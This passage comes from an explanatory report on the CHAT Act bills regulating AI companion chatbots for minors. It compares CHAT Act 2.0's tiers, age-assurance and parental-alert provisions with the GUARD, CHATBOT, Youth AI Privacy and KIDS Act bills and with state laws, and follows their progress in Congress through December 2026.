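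The boundaries between the tiers are also unclear. Tier II excludes chatbots that people use for "quasi-therapeutic support," and tier III includes those that people reasonably use for it. Lonely teenagers use companions for such support, and Character.AI's users had made therapist characters. If this use puts the whole app in tier III, minors could not open it without a professional's supervision. A tutoring chatbot qualifies for tier I only if it is incapable of offering companionship, which is hard to guarantee for anything built on a large language model. A tutor that failed this test, and that nobody used mainly for company, might fall into no tier and be subject only to the general duties.

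### A date of birth and a parent's contact details

In return for these rules, Husted gave up the age-verification requirement at the center of his first bill. CHAT Act 2.0 requires "age assurance," which must include the user's age and date of birth. It names no method of checking and sets no standard of accuracy, so a company could argue that a typed birthday is enough. The requirement applies when someone opens an account, and the bill no longer freezes existing accounts. A 15-year-old who had already joined as an adult could apparently keep using the account without a new check.

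The new bill also no longer requires parental consent, except for the sale or sharing of data. To open an account, a minor or a parent must supply contact information for a parent or guardian, and the company must switch on parental controls and a system for alerting the parent to suicidal thoughts. No one has to confirm that the contact information belongs to a parent or guardian, so a minor could enter a second email address of their own and receive the alerts instead. The new bill is more useful to parents who know about the account, because it would let them monitor and limit their child's use, which the 2025 bill did not.

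The safe harbor is also gone. This may partly make up for the weak age check, because the duties protect anyone who is actually under 18, and a company that accepts false birthdays could no longer use the safe harbor as a defense. To collect civil penalties, the FTC would still have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The agency could also write binding rules, which it might use to require better checks; the 2025 bill provided only for guidance. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment instead of a year.

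Husted's release and Sen. Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026) both promise "pre-deployment risk assessments" for higher-risk systems, but the bill's text doesn't require them. The closest provision is a risk management program for tier III, in which employees monitor chatbots, learn crisis de-escalation and keep records. It doesn't require companies to test a chatbot before releasing it. The bill also orders a federal study of self-harm, manipulation and exploitation linked to tiers II and III, but companies would not have to wait for its results. Both releases also mention "use limits." The bill requires reminders to take a break and lets parents set limits, but it doesn't cap anyone's time.

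Early coverage, such as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, mostly relayed the senators' description. Two weeks after the bill's introduction, ITIF, one of the signers of the 2025 letter, published a report on chatbot bills in general, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose recommended parental controls, definitions with exclusions, and measures for conversations in which children mention suicide, all of which CHAT Act 2.0 has in some form. Ambrose advised against age checks for all users, content restrictions, warning labels, time limits and bans on targeted advertising. On those points, ITIF would have had about as much to object to in the rewrite as in the original.

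Ambrose's alternative to age checks is a "child flag" that a parent switches on once in a device's settings. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, and no one would have to upload a document. The flag would work only if parents used it. J.F.'s parents probably would have used it, but it would have kept him off Character.AI only if the law treated the app as age-restricted.

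## What happened to the bills in Congress, up to December 2026

None of the three CHAT Act bills appears to have had a hearing, a markup or a vote. Most bills never reach a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it to the full chamber.

Husted introduced the 2025 bill on 4 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Its only cosponsor, according to PRIA's bill tracker *CHAT Act*, was Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, who signed on two months later. In June 2026 another tracker, Congress Docket's *CHAT Act*, still listed no action after the referral. The House version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 22 January 2026, and LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7218* also showed no further action as of June. Megan Garcia's testimony in September 2025 was to a different committee, at a hearing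 on chatbots in general.

CHAT Act 2.0 reached the Senate Commerce Committee on 28 July 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's record. Eight days later, the committee met to mark up five bills on children's online safety. Its agenda, *Executive Session 24* (2026), included neither of Husted's bills. A likely reason is that the committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had his own chatbot bill. CHAT Act 2.0's late arrival doesn't fully explain the omission, because the committee did take up a bill on AI toys that came later, as the bill numbers show (S. 5171 for the toy bill, S. 5154 for CHAT Act 2.0).

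### The chatbot bills that moved

Four other bills with rules on minors and chatbots got further than Husted's.

| Bill | What it would mean for minors | Furthest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 CHAT Act and House version | Companion chatbots only with a parent's consent | Referred to committee |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Companions allowed, with limits; therapeutic chatbots only under a professional | Referred to committee |
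| GUARD Act | No AI companions | Approved by Senate Judiciary |
| CHATBOT Act | Under 13, only through a parent's "family account"; from 13 to 17, with a parent's consent | Approved by Senate Commerce |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbots allowed, with limits on advertising, design and data use | Approved by Senate Commerce |
| KIDS Act | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Passed by the House |

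The GUARD Act is the strictest of the bills. Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the September hearing, introduced it on 28 October 2025 with one Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from his office, describes a ban on providing AI companions to minors, even if their parents approve. The bill would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content. Under a ban, companies would not have to prove who a child's parent is, but adults would still have to prove their age.

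The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, after an amendment limited its age verification to companion chatbots, Roll Call reported. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but said he still had "questions and concerns" about privacy and data security. The bill went on the Senate calendar on 11 May, making it eligible for a full Senate vote, and Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* listed no later action by June. Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced an almost identical bill in the House, according to PYMNTS.

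Cruz voted for the GUARD Act, although only days earlier he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced the CHATBOT Act, which leaves the decision to parents. According to *CHATBOT Act*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the original version, a child under 13 could use an AI chatbot only through a family account, in which a parent sets time limits, turns off notifications and monitors use. Parents of teenagers would have to consent to an account but could decline the family version, in which case the teenager's settings would stay fixed at the most protective level.

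This bill would give parents the access that Megan Garcia had asked Congress for. A family account would include a "full record of the conversations and activity." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quoted that phrase from the bill in a letter of opposition, EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), and warned that such an archive would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. Many chatbot companies already store conversations, so the added danger depends on how much more the bill would make them keep, and for how long.

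EFF's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the CHATBOT Act covers assistants that teenagers use for homework and research as well as companions. A 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to ask an AI a question that she could look up on Wikipedia without permission. The 2025 CHAT Act would require consent only for companion chatbots.

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, took another approach in the Youth AI Privacy Act, which he introduced in March 2026. The bill would bar companies from advertising to minors through chatbots or training AI models on minors' personal data, and would limit manipulative design, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, had endorsed the bill.

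### The Commerce Committee's markup of 5 August 2026

Four bills advanced by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists them as the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act, the toy bill and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which mainly concerns social media. The toy bill would order a study of AI-enabled toys and a plan from two federal agencies, but it would not set rules for the toys.

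The fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would make pornography sites verify users' ages. The committee voted 15 to 13 for it, with Republicans in favor and Democrats opposed, but too few senators attended in person for the result to count, so the committee has to vote again. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, first reports this correctly but later lists the SCREEN Act among the bills that advanced.

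Husted's first bill also centered on age verification. The split doesn't prove that Democrats would have opposed him, since every Democrat on the Judiciary Committee had voted for the GUARD Act, which requires age verification for companion chatbots. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, said only that she could not support the SCREEN Act "as written today."

Senators also disagreed about how long a chatbot should keep information about a child. Markey's revised bill set a default limit of 30 days, which a parent could extend. Cruz wanted to let parents opt out of automatic deletion altogether, because a long memory can make a chatbot more useful, for example to a child learning a language. Markey replied that highly personalized conversations can deepen a child's attachment and weaken a chatbot's safeguards.

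LaCasse's *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* reported that Cruz's amendment to remove Markey's 30-day limit passed 15 to 13 on party lines, but Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the limit had survived. The committee's list of adopted amendments includes one from Cruz, which supports LaCasse's account. CHAT Act 2.0 is stricter than Markey's limit because it would ban companion chatbots from keeping nearly any memory of a minor's past chats, so Husted's fellow Republicans on the committee would probably have tried to loosen it.

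Some of the CHAT Act's ideas did advance that day as part of another bill, the CHATBOT Act. It now included regular notices that the user is talking to AI, a ban on giving minors obscene material, and a duty to tell a parent when a minor asks about suicide. The office of Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said all of these came from the SAFE KIDS Act, his bill with Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Any of them could also have come from Husted's 2025 bill, which had similar provisions, but Curtis's office did not mention it.

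The committee also added two amendments by Andy Kim to the CHATBOT Act. The committee's announcement lists them only as "Kim 1" and "Kim 2," so it is unclear whether they contain language from his bill with Husted.

The duty to alert parents seems narrower than in the 2025 CHAT Act. Curtis's office said it applies whenever a minor asks about suicide, but Cruz told the committee that companies would notify parents when the child "is connected to a family account." If Cruz described it correctly, a parent who had consented to a child's separate account would not be alerted if the child confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. The 2025 CHAT Act would have required the alert because it would have linked every minor's account to a parent's.

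The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists supporters of the bill as different as the American Federation of Teachers and Citizens for Renewing America. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and KOSA. It said parents should manage their children's online habits with existing tools.

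### The dispute between the House and the Senate

The House had already passed its own package. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 3 March 2026, less than six weeks after Lawler's bill reached the same committee. The first version advanced along party lines. Guthrie then negotiated a compromise with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, and the House passed it on 29 June by 267 to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes.

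The package would require chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). This disclosure resembles the CHAT Act's popup. The package would also restrict disappearing messages for minors and require age verification for online pornography.

The chambers disagree mainly about social media. The Senate's KOSA would impose a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House's KIDS Act has a section also called the Kids Online Safety Act, but it lacks this duty. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), that section would require companies to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against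 a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence, drugs and gambling.

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate bill, called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. Opponents of a duty of care reply that a platform cannot know which post will make a teenager anxious, and might remove lawful discussion as a precaution. EFF feared that the duty would close forums where people with addictions help one another. The tech industry group NetChoice objected to both bills on free speech grounds but called the House compromise "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's approach.

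The dispute also affects chatbots because the House put its chatbot rule in the same package. CHAT Act 2.0 might have become part of the dispute itself, because its duty to take "reasonable measures" against emotional dependency looks much more like the Senate's duty of care than the House's list of policies. Husted was also on the Senate's side, having joined KOSA as a cosponsor in December 2025.

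Preemption of state law is the other obstacle. Guthrie and Pallone wrote the KIDS Act to set minimum protections that states could exceed, and they left out any clause displacing state AI laws. Even so, a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their authority. Cantwell said it would let social media companies win dismissal of cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. The White House wanted more preemption, and Blackburn was working with it on a package that would combine KOSA with limits on some state AI laws.

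After the August markup, Cruz said he would seek Senate floor votes and keep negotiating with the House. Just before the October recess, Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

On 9 October the chambers still had no agreement, and members of both refused to compromise on the duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican on the House committee, wanted a final package to include a minimum age for social media, but she knew of no negotiations on it during the recess. She knew that House and Senate staff had met on several subjects and guessed that children's online safety was "probably one of them." That left supporters the lame-duck session,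 between the November election and the end of the Congress, to pass a bill.

### State laws on companion chatbots

Meanwhile, states had passed their own chatbot laws. California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human. It also lets people injured by a violation sue the company, which the 2025 CHAT Act would not have allowed.

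Washington and Oregon followed with their own laws in 2026. K-12 Dive reports that Washington's law requires companion chatbots to disclose to minors that they are not human. Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit content and prolonged emotional relationships with minors. The later CHAT Act 2.0 contains very similar duties, but it would cover educational tools, which both states exempt.

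Husted's title also appears in HB 2031, which is listed on LegiPlex as a bill that "establishes the 'Children Harmed by AI Technology Act.'" It is apparently a state bill, though the listing does not include the state.

The preemption dispute could affect these laws. If Congress blocked state AI laws and passed only a disclosure rule, teenagers in Washington could lose protections they already have.

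### The Ohio election and the end of the Congress

Husted lost his seat on 3 November 2026 to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had served three terms in the Senate before his defeat in 2024. Brown led by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). The special election was for the last two years of JD Vance's term, so Brown can take office before the new Congress begins in January. Brown has said that Husted's term ends on 15 December.

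A bill does not lapse when its sponsor leaves, so both Senate versions of the CHAT Act and Lawler's version remain pending until the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. No committee has acted on them, and their most realistic chance of becoming law before then is for negotiators to include some of their language in a larger bill.

On 3 January, every bill that has not passed both chambers will lapse, including the KIDS Act and the four bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August. Kim, whose term runs until January 2031, could reintroduce CHAT Act 2.0 without Husted. It would get a new number and go back to a committee.
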